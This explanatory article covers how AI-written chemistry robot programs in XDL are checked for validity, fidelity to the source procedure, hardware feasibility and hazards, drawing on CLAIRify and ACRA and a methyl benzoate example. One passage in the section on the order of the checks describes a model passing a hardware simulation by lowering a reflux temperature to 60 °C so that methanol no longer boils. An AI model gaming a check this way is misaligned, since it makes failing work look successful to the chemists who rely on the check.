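# Checking AI-written chemistry programs before a robot runs them

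## How a written synthesis becomes a robot program

Chemists record how to make a compound in short prose procedures, which list what to mix, how long to heat it and how to isolate the product. A laboratory robot needs the same information as a program. Until recently, a person wrote that program by hand or corrected a draft from rule-based software. Since about 2023, research groups have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this translation. A model's program can look right and still contain a mistake that spoils the product, damages equipment or injures someone, so these groups check it before the robot runs it. They test whether the program follows the rules of its programming language, whether it matches the source procedure, whether the robot at hand can carry it out, and whether the chemistry is safe to attempt. *Verification and execution of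 the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes ACRA, a system built at the University of Glasgow that makes all of these checks except the one for chemical safety.

### What a robot needs that a chemist does not

Procedures written for chemists leave out many details. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) write in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that a procedure may only imply the order and speed of additions, mention the need for an inert atmosphere several sentences before it matters, or give amounts from which the reader must calculate a concentration. They also note that procedures rarely mention the limits of the equipment. Hammer, Leonov and colleagues (2021) write in *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* that most published procedures lack details such as the stirring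 rate, and that the actual temperature meant by "room temperature" can affect the result.

A trained chemist fills these gaps without much thought, partly by drawing on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to anticipate problems from experience in this knowledge. A chemist who sees a flask begin to foam slows the addition, but a robot keeps pumping unless it has a sensor for foam and an instruction to stop. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, by chemists at Glasgow, calls platforms that run without sensors dangerous.

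The program has to specify the vessel, the substance and its amount, the temperature, the duration and the place in the sequence for every operation. Vessels cause trouble because a written synthesis refers to the material ("the mixture", "the organic layer", "the residue") and the program has to identify the container holding it. Once a chemist has separated a liquid into two layers, there are two containers, and every later step must name the correct one.

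### From a sentence to device commands

Leroy Cronin's group in Glasgow built a robot called the Chemputer, which connects fairly ordinary laboratory equipment (reactors, filters, separators) through a shared line of pumps and valves called the backbone. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system*, Steiner and colleagues (2019) used it to make three pharmaceutical compounds, including sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra. The programs for these early runs were low-level hardware instructions that someone had to write by hand for that one machine, which was slow and error-prone.

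*A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) introduced a layer above those instructions, called the Chemical Description Language, or XDL. XDL is a set of tags in XML, a common format for structured text. An XDL file lists the hardware and reagents that a synthesis needs, then the steps in order. The 2020 version had 44 top-level steps, with names close to those chemists use, such as Add, Separate and Evaporate.

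Mehr and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence that tells the reader to add 125 mL of acetic acid with stirring and then heat the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. In simplified XDL it becomes two steps:

```xml
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="acetic acid" volume="125 mL" stir="true"/>
<HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="87 °C" time="15 h" stir="true"/>
```

At this point, "reactor" doesn't refer to a particular vessel. The software works out from the two steps what any machine would need to run them: a reactor with a stirrer, a flask of acetic acid, a way to move liquid between them, and a heater whose range includes 87 °C.

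A second file, the hardware graph, describes the machine that is actually available. "Graph" has its mathematical meaning here, a set of points joined by lines. As Hammer and colleagues explain, each module of the robot is a point with its own network address, and each route along which material can travel, such as a tube or the path of a robot arm, is a line. The part of the graph that matters for the acetic acid sentence might look like this:

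```
acetic acid flask ─── valve ─── reactor (on a heater with stirrer)
                        │
                      pump
```

The software then matches requirements to modules. If no heater on the graph reaches 87 °C, it reports the shortfall, and the user must change the procedure or the platform, meaning the robot and its attached devices. If everything matches, the software compiles the program by splitting each step into smaller ones until only commands that the devices accept remain. For the Add step, the valve opens towards the flask, the pump draws liquid in, the valve turns towards the reactor and the pump pushes the liquid out. A pump with a 25 mL syringe would have to do this five times to deliver 125 mL. The HeatChill step becomes a temperature setting, a stirring command and a timer.

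Compilation also adds operations that are not part of the chemistry and that the chemist never has to write. Every liquid on the Chemputer passes through the same backbone, so the software inserts rinses between transfers and chooses the rinsing solvent by a set of compatibility rules. The chemist still has to make sure that the bench matches the graph, because software that reads only the graph cannot detect a bottle of the wrong liquid in the right position.

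### XDL and Python

Much laboratory automation uses ordinary programming languages instead. The OT-2, a commercial robot from the company Opentrons, moves a pipette over a deck with numbered slots for plates and racks, and its users program it in Python. In a sample program from Opentrons, the opening lines place a 96-well plate in slot 1 and a rack of pipette tips in slot 2 and attach a 300 µL pipette to the left mount. The pipette then takes a tip, moves 100 µL from one well to another and drops the tip. The core of a program in this style is very short (an illustration):

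```python
pipette.pick_up_tip()
pipette.aspirate(200, reservoir["A1"])
pipette.dispense(200, plate["C4"])
pipette.drop_tip()
```

A program of this kind specifies its hardware, down to the slot and the well, so a laboratory with a different robot would have to rewrite it. XDL leaves these details to the hardware graph. Huang, Pipe and colleagues (2025) point out in *TARMAC* that a syringe pump on a Chemputer, a pipetting head on an Opentrons robot and a robot arm can all perform the same XDL addition step. They regard this as both a strength and a weakness, because the step does not specify which device should act or at what scale. A program can be correct XDL even if no machine in the laboratory can run it.

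Pagel and colleagues combined the two approaches by running XDL programs on an OT-2 as well as on a Chemputer. They gave the language model a shortened XDL manual containing only the steps already available on the OT-2, and made two compounds that way.

For checking, the main advantage of XDL is its small, closed vocabulary. A parser (a program that reads code and tests it against the grammar of the language) can reject any step or property that is not on the list. Python's grammar permits far more, including a program that draws liquid from an empty well. But language models are trained on enormous amounts of Python and very little XDL. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT-3 model to convert ten procedures into XDL without any description of the language. It produced no XDL for any of them, and for most it rephrased the English. GPT-3 is several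 generations old, but the usual remedy is still to put the language's manual in the prompt.

### Translation before and after language models

Mehr and colleagues used a rule-based program, SynthReader, for the translation. It labels the reagents, amounts and temperatures in a text, uses familiar sentence structures to connect them to actions, and converts each action into one or more XDL steps. It relies on 16,582 patterns, such as "a solution of [reagent] in [reagent]", most of which the group generated automatically from smaller fragments. A statistical classifier helps to recognise chemical names, which are too numerous to list, and a built-in table of physical properties supplies values such as boiling points. The group ran 12 syntheses from the literature on the Chemputer this way, including one of the anaesthetic lidocaine, which gave a 53% yield from the unmodified published text.

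They also warned users not to trust the output blindly, since the patterns will never cover every wording. As a safeguard, an editor called ChemIDE displayed each step as a plain English sentence, and a chemist compared the steps with the original text and corrected them before compilation.

Skreta and colleagues replaced the patterns with a language model. Their system, CLAIRify, gives the model the XDL manual and the procedure, checks the resulting program with a rule-based verifier, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. On 108 organic syntheses, CLAIRify produced a program for 105 and SynthReader for 92. On 40 household-chemistry instructions, written in a plainer style than SynthReader's rules were designed for, CLAIRify produced a program for all 40 and SynthReader for none. Chemists then compared the two systems' programs for each of the 108 syntheses without knowing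 which system had written which. They preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and rated the rest about equal. The procedures they judged were under 1,000 characters long, and the group did not run the 108 syntheses.

In one of their examples, the procedure is to cool a solution of the oxidising agent m-CPBA to 0 °C and add a second solution drop by drop. SynthReader reduced this to a single Add step with a volume of zero. CLAIRify's program was clearly better, preparing the two solutions in separate vessels, V1 and V2, and then combining them. But although every line is acceptable XDL, the program cools V2, which is still empty at that point, instead of V1, which holds the m-CPBA. It also specifies three minutes of cooling, though the procedure gives no time, and omits the instruction to add the second solution slowly.

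Language models changed the kind of error as well as the number. Rule-based translators tend to drop whatever text they fail to match, and a chemist can often notice the gap. A language model usually returns something that reads like a complete procedure. Skreta and colleagues found fewer missing actions in CLAIRify's programs than in SynthReader's, but more wrong actions, such as reusing a vessel without washing it. Wrong actions are probably harder to catch by reading than missing ones, which is one reason to automate part of the chemist's review.

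### An example: methyl benzoate

A common teaching experiment makes a convenient running example:

> Dissolve 5.0 g benzoic acid in 50 mL methanol and add 1 mL concentrated sulfuric acid. Reflux for 2 hours. Cool, neutralise with 50 mL sodium bicarbonate solution, and extract three times with 30 mL ethyl acetate.

Benzoic acid and methanol react to give methyl benzoate and water. Sulfuric acid, a catalyst, speeds up the reaction. Refluxing a mixture means boiling it under a condenser, which turns the vapour back into liquid and returns it to the flask. Sodium bicarbonate, a mild base, then neutralises the acid. To extract the product, the chemist shakes the watery mixture with ethyl acetate, which dissolves the product and forms a separate layer, then draws off that layer.

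The exact quantities are illustrative, and teaching laboratories vary them. Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Methyl Benzoate* calls for 15 g of benzoic acid, 50 mL of methanol, 2 mL of sulfuric acid and about four hours of reflux, while Mustansiriyah University (2019) lists 0.1 mol of benzoic acid (about 12 g) with 40 mL of methanol and 3 mL of sulfuric acid. All of these recipes use far more methanol than the reaction consumes, because the reaction is reversible and stops at an equilibrium. A laboratory handout from TCU (Texas Christian University) has students assume an equilibrium constant of 3:

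K = [methyl benzoate][water] / [benzoic acid][methanol] = 3

The example starts with 0.041 mol of benzoic acid and about 1.24 mol of methanol, a thirtyfold excess. With K = 3, about 99% of the benzoic acid has turned into methyl benzoate at equilibrium. With equal amounts of the two, only about 63% would. A mistake in a single amount can therefore reduce the amount of product by a third without causing any error message.

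The opening of the procedure could look like this in XDL. This is a simplified illustration and not a program to run:

```xml
<Hardware>
  <Component id="reactor" type="reactor"/>
  <Component id="separator" type="separator"/>
</Hardware>
<Reagents>
  <Reagent name="benzoic acid"/>
  <Reagent name="methanol"/>
  <Reagent name="sulfuric acid"/>
</Reagents>
<Procedure>
  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="benzoic acid" mass="5.0 g"/>
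  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="methanol" volume="50 mL"/>
  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="sulfuric acid" volume="1 mL" stir="true"/>
  <HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="65 °C" time="2 h" stir="true"/>
  <HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="25 °C" time="30 min" stir="true"/>
</Procedure>
```

Several values here are not in the text. The 65 °C comes from the boiling point of methanol, and the 25 °C and 30 minutes are one reading of "cool". The text also omits the concentration of the bicarbonate solution and how fast to add it.

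### Four kinds of fault

A program can be **invalid**, meaning it breaks the rules of its language or uses something it has not defined. Suppose the second Add step read `vessel="flask"`. The hardware list contains a reactor and a separator but no flask, so the program could not compile. In another case, from Skreta and colleagues, the model wrote "boiling point" as a temperature and "until it becomes white" as a time, where XDL needs numbers. The validity check uses a parser or a set of rules to look for faults like these. It needs the program and the language definition but not the source procedure.

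An **unfaithful** program is valid XDL for a different experiment. If the model leaves out the line that adds sulfuric acid, every remaining line still parses, but the mixture will hardly react in two hours. Or the model might write one 30 mL extraction instead of three. If methyl benzoate is five times as concentrated in the ethyl acetate as in the water layer once the two have settled, and the water layer is 100 mL, a single extraction leaves 100/(100 + 5 × 30), or 40%, of the product behind. Three extractions of 30 mL each leave 0.4³, or about 6%. The discrepancy check compares the program with the source procedure to find missing, added, altered or misordered steps. In ACRA, a critique agent does this using a second language-model prompt.

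An **infeasible** program contains a step the platform cannot perform. On a platform whose heater stops at 60 °C, the reflux step above will fail even though it is valid and matches the text. Platforms differ widely in what they can do. Mehr and colleagues estimated that the six most basic hardware modules would suffice for about 60% of 523 published procedures. Hardware-constrained simulation checks for infeasible steps by running the program on a software model of the platform.

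Finally, a program can be **hazardous** even if it passes every test described so far. Bicarbonate releases carbon dioxide when it meets acid. One millilitre of concentrated sulfuric acid contains about 0.018 mol of acid, which can release twice that amount of gas, or nearly 0.9 litres at room temperature. A chemist adds the bicarbonate in portions to an open flask. A program that pumps all 50 mL at once into a closed reactor does not contradict the source procedure and may stay within the limits of every pump and valve. Finding this kind of fault requires reviewing the chemistry itself. Pagel and colleagues report a milder case from a test in which ACRA had no access to its reference data. A program for refluxing a methanol-based solution passed validation even though its temperature was too high.

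### The order of the checks

The checks run roughly from least to most demanding, and each relies on the one before, since software must parse a program before simulating it.

```
source procedure
       ↓
language model writes the program  ←─────────────┐
       ↓                                         │
validity check ──────────────────── errors ──────┤
       ↓                                         │
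discrepancy check ───────────────── errors ──────┤
       ↓                                         │
hardware-constrained simulation ─── errors ──────┘
       ↓
review of the chemistry
       ↓
release to the robot
```

The arrows on the right show the repair loop. When a check finds errors, the software sends them back to the model, which rewrites the program and submits it again. In ACRA, the model must locate the part of the program behind each error before correcting those lines. Pagel and colleagues allow at most six rounds before they count the translation as failed. ACRA's automatic checks end with the simulation. Other systems add a review of hazards, a test against laboratory rules or a rehearsal of the robot's movements.

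The rewritten program has to go through the earlier checks again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. For example, a model told that the heater stops at 60 °C can make the program pass the simulation by changing 65 to 60, but the methanol will then not boil.

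## Completing the written procedure before translation

The discrepancy check treats the source procedure as correct, so it misses errors and omissions in that text. If the procedure gives no temperature, a program with any temperature matches it, and a program that faithfully repeats a mistake in the procedure also passes. Some groups therefore add the details a trained chemist would have supplied before they translate the procedure.

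Even carefully tested procedures need completing before translation. The journal *Organic Syntheses* publishes a method only after independent chemists have repeated it. Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues (2022), in *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU*, took many of their reactions from that journal and still had to develop the procedures further before the reactions worked on the robot. They point out that writing a procedure in XDL gives each missing value a definite place but does not supply the value.

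Other texts may be impossible to correct. ACRA changed an implausible 30 extractions to 3 in a published synthesis of a sugar derivative, but when Pagel and colleagues ran the procedure, none of the starting material reacted. A chemist who then followed the published text closely could not make the reaction work either. Checking the program against the text could not have revealed that the reaction would fail.

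*Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* describes software that completes a protocol in a separate stage. The software puts the protocol into a structured form, fills in the missing meaning, and only then links the steps to their execution.

### What the text leaves out

Chemists often identify a substance by a number ("compound 7"), an abbreviation or an imprecise term. In webinar slides, Carson (2026) contrasts what authors meant by terms such as "ester", "thiazole" and "KSCOMe" (a compressed formula for potassium thioacetate) with how an AI agent interpreted them. Carson recommends giving such agents controlled lists of catalysts, solvents and reagents.

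A clearly named reagent can also be underspecified. The methyl benzoate procedure gives no concentration for its sodium bicarbonate solution. Neutralising 1 mL of concentrated sulfuric acid takes about 0.037 mol of bicarbonate. Fifty millilitres of a saturated solution contain about 0.057 mol, which is enough. The same volume of a 5% solution, another common laboratory stock, contains about 0.030 mol and would leave a fifth of the acid unneutralised.

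A written procedure can also be incomplete because it refers to a "general procedure." A paper on forty related compounds usually describes the method once and then gives each compound a few lines that refer back to it. The general procedure often lists amounts in moles or equivalents (multiples of the amount of the main reactant), because the mass depends on which compound the chemist is making. Software must extract both texts, since the compound's entry omits the steps and the general procedure omits the specific starting material.

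"Reflux" specifies a temperature indirectly, through the boiling point of the solvent, which is about 65 °C for methanol and 111 °C for toluene. Dissolved substances raise the boiling point, by a degree or two in the methyl benzoate flask. A mixture of solvents may boil at a temperature not listed in any table of pure solvents.

An instruction to add a liquid "dropwise" doesn't specify a rate. In one of its robot runs, ACRA translated the word into a 10-minute transfer. Whether that is slow enough depends on the volume. With drops of about 0.05 mL, adding 5 mL in 10 minutes means 10 drops a minute, while adding 50 mL means 100 drops a minute, which is close to a thin stream. Pagel and colleagues conclude that such best guesses are chemically reasonable in most cases, but they base this on experiments covering only six reactions.

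Conditions such as "until it turns white" are harder still, because the right duration is unknown until the experiment is under way. Mehr and colleagues wrote that XDL could in future support adding a reagent until the colour changes, using live feedback from instruments. Without such feedback, the translator has to substitute a number. When a procedure required a pH adjustment on a platform without pH control, ACRA estimated the volumes to add and labelled the step as not precisely executable. Another procedure, in German, called for lifting the flask halfway out of the oil bath. The robot could not do this, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C.

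### How ACRA fills the gaps

ACRA starts with the whole document, because a detail missing from a procedure is often on another page. One agent (a language model with a fixed set of instructions) reads the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. It collects the procedures, the analytical data and all chemical names with their abbreviations and synonyms into one record. The software also stores the original text in a searchable database. If a procedure refers to a general method described elsewhere, the translating model can query the database for the most relevant passages.

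Another agent then completes each procedure with systematic names and molar masses from PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds, and boiling points from a local table of solvents.

Tables do not cover matters of habit and judgement, so Pagel and colleagues built a store of resolved ambiguities, the Chemical Ambiguity Database. They began with five procedures and wrote an explanation for each piece of the text, setting out what an expert would take it to mean. An embedding model, which represents text as numbers, converts each piece into a list of 2,048 numbers such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each sentence of a new procedure, the software computes a list in the same way and looks for the stored pieces with the highest cosine similarity:

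similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means that the two lists, treated as arrows in space, point in almost the same direction. ACRA adds the explanations of the closest pieces to the model's prompt.

However, similarly worded instructions can describe different chemistry. "Heat the methanol solution to reflux" and "heat the toluene solution to reflux" differ by only one word, but toluene boils about 46 °C higher than methanol. A stored explanation is therefore safer if it gives a rule, such as "use the boiling point of the solvent", rather than a number.

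ACRA can also optionally ask a chemist questions. It stores each answer with the passage it concerns and can reuse it for later procedures. Pagel and colleagues found the store valuable but acknowledge that it needs extensive manual work, which limits how far it can grow.

The completing agent also sorts the procedures into three groups. "Executable" procedures contain everything needed, "blueprints" are general methods, and "incomplete" procedures lack necessary information. ACRA sends the executable procedures and the blueprints to translation. It extracted 717 procedures from ten publications and labelled 427 executable, 89 blueprints and 201 incomplete. The executable share was 60% for the ten publications, and higher for a PhD thesis (93 of 117) and a German undergraduate laboratory manual (48 of 57). The manual's high share may be because students need complete instructions.

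These counts are rough because the sorting is not very accurate. Pagel and colleagues checked 39 cases by hand and report an accuracy of 67.5% (which is exactly 27 out of 40, not 39). Three quarters of the errors came from ambiguous references to chemicals or from references to general procedures. If the same error rate held for all 717 procedures, about 230 would have the wrong label. Labelling a complete procedure incomplete wastes some of a chemist's time. Labelling an incomplete one executable is more serious, because it then goes to a language model that will probably fill in the missing details itself.

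### What happens without the extra information

Pagel and colleagues tested how much the added information helps by removing parts of it and translating 75 procedures in each run. Besides the sources described above, ACRA normally puts the five most similar earlier procedures and their XDL programs into the prompt. These examples come from a library that started with 62 pairs and gains another with each successful translation.

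| Information available | Valid XDL | Passed all automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 93.3% |
| No starting examples, but new successes added | 100% | 90.7% |
| No example programs | 100% | 89.3% |
| No example programs, ambiguity store or chemical data | 98.7% | 85.3% |

The number of successful procedures fell from 70 to 64 out of 75. Half of the drop came with removing the example programs, and half with removing the ambiguity store and the chemical data. The drop is small enough that chance could account for some of it. The test also left out retrieval from the source document, because the procedures came from a dataset rather than full papers. It therefore does not measure how well ACRA resolves references to general procedures, which were among the main causes of its sorting errors.

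A more basic limitation is that "success" here means passing ACRA's own checks, which can accept a wrongly filled gap. The program that overheated a methanol solution when ACRA had no reference data was a false pass (a faulty program that a check accepts).

The methyl benzoate procedure, which gives "reflux for 2 hours" but no temperature, shows how such an error can get through. Suppose the model writes 100 °C, the boiling point of water. The parser accepts this because it is a number with a proper unit. The critique agent finds two hours of heating in both the program and the text, and the text has no temperature that contradicts the program's. The simulation also accepts it if the heater can reach 100 °C.

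Methanol in an open flask under a condenser would stay near 65 °C however hot the heater became. The extra heat would make it boil harder, and if the condenser could not keep up, flammable vapour would escape and the flask could boil dry. In a sealed reactor, the liquid could reach 100 °C, where its vapour pressure is about 3.5 times atmospheric pressure.

An early version of the ACRA paper, *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2024), called the approach safe, in part because "hallucinations will not be chemputable", meaning that a robot could not run what a model had made up. The abstract of the 2026 paper no longer contains this claim. The methanol case contradicts it, since a robot can run a step with an invented temperature if that temperature is within the heater's range.

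### Invented chemical data

A similar error can occur in an amount. Zhang, Guy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging GPT-4 to transform chemistry from paper to practice*, used two prompts to program the EasyMax, a commercial laboratory reactor. The first told GPT-4 to calculate any missing masses or volumes, looking up molar masses where necessary, and to rewrite the procedure as single steps. The second told it to convert the steps into an XML file for the reactor. Where GPT-4 found no information, it could keep a template's default values, such as stirring at 400 revolutions per minute. The group reproduced three published reactions this way, adding the reagents by hand.

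Zhang and colleagues repeated the translation of a longer procedure in ten separate conversations. They report that GPT-4 gave the molar mass of one ingredient, 5,6-dichloropyrazine-2,3-dicarbonitrile, as 230.02 g/mol in all ten, when the correct value is 199.00 g/mol. The model multiplied correctly, but the wrong molar mass gave 138.01 mg each time instead of 119.40 mg, an excess of 16%.

The supplement also contains two Python scripts for another synthesis, which specify different masses of 4-fluorobenzaldehyde, 2.4822 g and 2.8022 g. The first is correct for 20 mmol, but the second is exactly the mass of 20 mmol of 4-fluorobenzoic acid, a closely related compound, and a user could not detect the error from the form of either script.

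GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but the improvement is uneven. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models on 528 questions about compounds and materials. Overall, 22% of the molecular formulas they gave were wrong. The error rate was 1% for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46% for Qwen3-235B. It also rose as compounds became less familiar, from zero for well-known ones to 58% for recently reported ones. Chemists who automate syntheses from new papers will often work with unfamiliar compounds.

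Polat and colleagues then added a checker that extracts each formula from the answer and compares it with PubChem. If the two disagree, the checker gives the model the database value and has it answer again. This reduced the error rate from 22% to 4%. The checker caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models corrected 97% of those once they had the right value, which would leave an error rate of 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%. The checker had missed almost all the remaining errors. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the checker could not read, and its error rate stayed at 50%.

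Having the models criticise their own answers without a database did not help. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), self-criticism corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Comparing repeated answers was better at detecting errors. When a model invented a formula for a rare compound, disagreement among its eight attempts exposed the error 86% of the time. But disagreement doesn't reveal the correct formula, and a model can also repeat the same wrong value, as GPT-4 did with its ten identical molar masses.

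Correct formulas do not guarantee correct amounts. Polat and colleagues gave a model 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass, in which the final answer depended on a formula or another checkable fact. Checking only the underlying fact did not improve the final answers, which were right 83% of the time before and 80% after. When software also computed the final quantity from the verified fact and corrected the model's answer if it differed, accuracy rose to 90%. A checker for synthesis programs should therefore look up the formula and also recalculate the milligrams the robot will dispense.

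Database checks can also reject correct values. In the same study, a simple check flagged 116 values for the band gap, an electronic property of solids, and 107 of them were right. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which are systematically lower. The same problem can occur with reflux temperatures. A chemist boiling methanol in an oil bath might set the bath to 80 °C, because the bath has to be hotter than the liquid. A check against methanol's boiling point would reject that setting unless it accounted for whether the platform controls the temperature of the bath or of the liquid. The reference data can also be wrong. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are proving good at finding errors in reference databases and decades-old papers.

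### Filling a gap, asking or refusing

When a detail is missing, software can fill it in, ask a chemist, or refuse to translate the procedure. The main argument for filling gaps automatically is that there are too many published reactions, more than 65 million according to Pagel and colleagues, for chemists to answer questions about each. Automatic filling works well for boiling points, molar masses and other facts that a program can look up, provided it records the source. It works less well for instructions such as "dropwise", because the right addition rate depends on the reaction.

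Asking the chemist is better when the answer depends on what is on the bench or what the chemist wants, such as which bottle of bicarbonate to use. AutoLabs (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, asks the user questions in a dialogue before it writes a protocol for a liquid-handling robot.

Machi, Akiyama and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for reviewing the results of automated conversion*, consider human review essential after any automatic conversion to XDL. Their interface highlights the actions, substances and conditions in the source text and shows it beside two candidate programs, one from a language model and one from a rule-based converter. They also found that their rule-based method was better than the older SynthReader at finding actions stated in the text, while SynthReader was better at supplying implicit ones, such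 as starting the stirrer after an addition.

Asking the chemist questions takes up the time automation was meant to save, and a chemist who gets twenty trivial questions may answer the important one carelessly. Reusing stored answers, as ACRA does, reduces the number of questions. But an answer that was right for one reaction can be wrong for the next, so the chemist should be able to see when the software has reused one.

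Refusing a procedure makes sense when the identity or amount of a key reagent is missing and neither the document nor a chemist can supply it. No default is reasonable in that case, and a wrong guess wastes material at best. But refusing every procedure that ACRA labelled incomplete would exclude 28% of those from the ten publications, including some that had been mislabelled.

The sensible choice therefore depends on the gap, and one procedure may need more than one approach. For methyl benzoate, the completed text could record these values and where each came from:

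| Written procedure | Completed value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Reflux for 2 hours" | 65 °C in the liquid, 2 h | Solvent table; time from the text |
| "Cool" | 25 °C | Default, marked for review |
| "Sodium bicarbonate solution" | Saturated, 50 mL | Chemist's answer; volume from the text |
| "Neutralise" | Add in portions, vessel open | Chemist's answer |

Once the procedure specifies 65 °C, the discrepancy check can flag a program that heats the mixture to 100 °C.

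## Checking that the program is valid

The validity check covers only the form of a program, not its chemistry. It uses no second language model and always gives the same result for the same program. The Cronin Group's Python package for XDL has one command to load a program and another to compile it for a hardware graph, so loading doesn't depend on a particular machine.

### The checks, one at a time

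CLAIRify's verifier first tests whether the text is XML. It then checks the tags and their properties, and finally the hardware and reagents that the program declares. ACRA's parser also checks units. The following draft of the methyl benzoate program, made up for illustration, contains a fault for each of these checks. Its hardware list declares only the reactor and the separator.

```
 1  <Reagents>
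 2    <Reagent name="benzoic acid"/>
 3    <Reagent name="methanol"/>
 4  </Reagents>
 5  <Procedure>
 6    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="benzoic acid" mass="5.0 g"/>
 7    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="methanol" quantity="50 mL"/>
 8    <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="sulfuric acid" volume="1" stir="true"/>
 9    <Boil vessel="reactor" time="2 h"/>
10    <HeatChill vessel="flask" temp="25 °C" stir="true">
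11  </Procedure>
```

Suppose the language has these rules. An Add step needs a vessel, a reagent and either a mass or a volume. A HeatChill step needs a vessel, a temperature and a time. Each may also have a `stir` property, but no others.

Every tag in XML has to close, either with a slash before the final bracket or with a matching closing tag. Line 10 has neither, so the parser reaches the end of the procedure with the HeatChill step still open:

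```
line 11: found </Procedure>, expected </HeatChill>
```

This is the only message in the first round. Until the model adds the slash, the verifier cannot detect the remaining faults because it cannot identify where each step begins and ends.

In the second round, the verifier goes through the steps. It looks up each tag in the list of actions and finds no Boil. For the actions it knows, it compares the properties with those the language requires and permits, then tests whether each amount has a usable unit. Finally, it looks for every vessel and reagent in the lists of declared items. The result might look like this:

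```
line 7:   Add does not allow the property "quantity"
line 7:   Add needs either "mass" or "volume"
line 8:   volume "1" has no unit
line 8:   reagent "sulfuric acid" is not declared
line 9:   action "Boil" does not exist
line 10:  HeatChill needs the property "time"
line 10:  vessel "flask" is not declared
```

The model receives this list with the draft and rewrites the program. It adds sulfuric acid to the reagents and changes lines 7 to 10:

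```xml
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="methanol" volume="50 mL"/>
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="sulfuric acid" volume="1 mL" stir="true"/>
<HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="65 °C" time="2 h" stir="true"/>
<HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="25 °C" time="30 min" stir="true"/>
```

If the model had replaced Boil with HeatChill but left out the temperature, the verifier would have reported the omission in a third round. It could not have reported it earlier because it has no rules for an action that does not exist. Skreta and colleagues show a real case where correcting the first errors exposed new ones, including a vessel the robot did not have. The model needed three rounds to produce a valid program.

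The error messages show what is wrong, but not which correction is right. The model could also have removed the error about the flask by adding a flask to the hardware list. The program would then be valid, but the robot would cool an empty flask while the hot mixture stayed in the reactor. Likewise, a program that called for "1 L" of sulfuric acid instead of "1 mL" would pass the check, because both units are valid.

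A list of the available equipment and reagents prevents some of these false repairs. CLAIRify can put such a list in the model's prompt and reject any program that uses anything not on it. If the list contained only a reactor and a separator, declaring a flask would produce another error. But CLAIRify checks only names against the list, so it would not catch a step that heats the reactor above its limit of, say, 60 °C.

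### The repair loop in CLAIRify

CLAIRify was an early use of a verifier's messages to correct a language model's XDL. In plain pseudocode, its algorithm is:

```
program = model(XDL manual, procedure)
errors  = verifier(program)
rounds  = 1

while there are errors and rounds < 10:
    program = model(XDL manual, procedure, program, errors)
    errors  = verifier(program)
    rounds  = rounds + 1

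if there are no errors: pass the program on
otherwise: report a failure to the user
```

The first prompt contains the XDL manual, any limits on equipment and reagents, and the procedure. Each later prompt repeats all of this and adds the latest faulty program, a statement that it was incorrect, a list of its errors, one per line, and a request to fix them. It leaves out any programs before the latest one.

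Skreta and colleagues tested how much of this feedback the model needs, using ten procedures that they kept out of the main test:

| Feedback after a failed check | Valid programs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The faulty program and a bare statement that it was not correct | 0 |
| The latest errors, without the program | 3 |
| All errors from earlier rounds, without the program | 5 |
| The faulty program and its latest errors | 10 |

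The errors and the program are useful only together. The error that Add does not allow "quantity" is hard to fix without the step where it occurs. A model first given XDL in its prompt is also unlikely to find its mistakes if it is told only that some exist. With ten procedures, the difference between three and five successes could easily be chance, but the difference between none and ten is too large to be chance. The full method also worked well in the main test, where it produced valid programs for 105 of 108 syntheses.

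Other systems use similar loops. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent in which a language model revises a robot's action sequence in response to errors and warnings, then prompts the user for permission to start. The limit on attempts varies. *PRISM* (2026), which covers programs for liquid-handling robots, allows at most three corrections.

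### What the verifier caught

On the 108 syntheses, CLAIRify called its verifier 2.58 times per procedure on average. Some programs passed at once, and others used all ten attempts. The 40 household-chemistry instructions, which were shorter and simpler, needed 1.15 calls on average and never more than three. Skreta and colleagues counted the errors by type:

| Error | 108 syntheses | 40 household instructions |
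|---|---|---|
| Required property missing | 306 | 3 |
| Property not allowed | 174 | 26 |
| Wrong tag | 120 | 40 |
| Action does not exist | 21 | – |
| Hardware or reagent not declared | 15 | 47 |
| Text cannot be parsed as XML | 6 | – |

Three quarters of the 642 errors in the first column concern properties, and fewer than 1% concern XML itself. This makes sense for a model that had seen a great deal of XML in training but hardly any XDL. It could write well-formed tags but did not reliably choose the right properties for them. Describing the properties better in the manual would therefore probably save more rounds than adding advice on XML.

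Undeclared items were the most common error in the household set, mainly because those runs had a fixed list of equipment. The robot had just one mixing container, called "beaker", and a program that used any other name failed.

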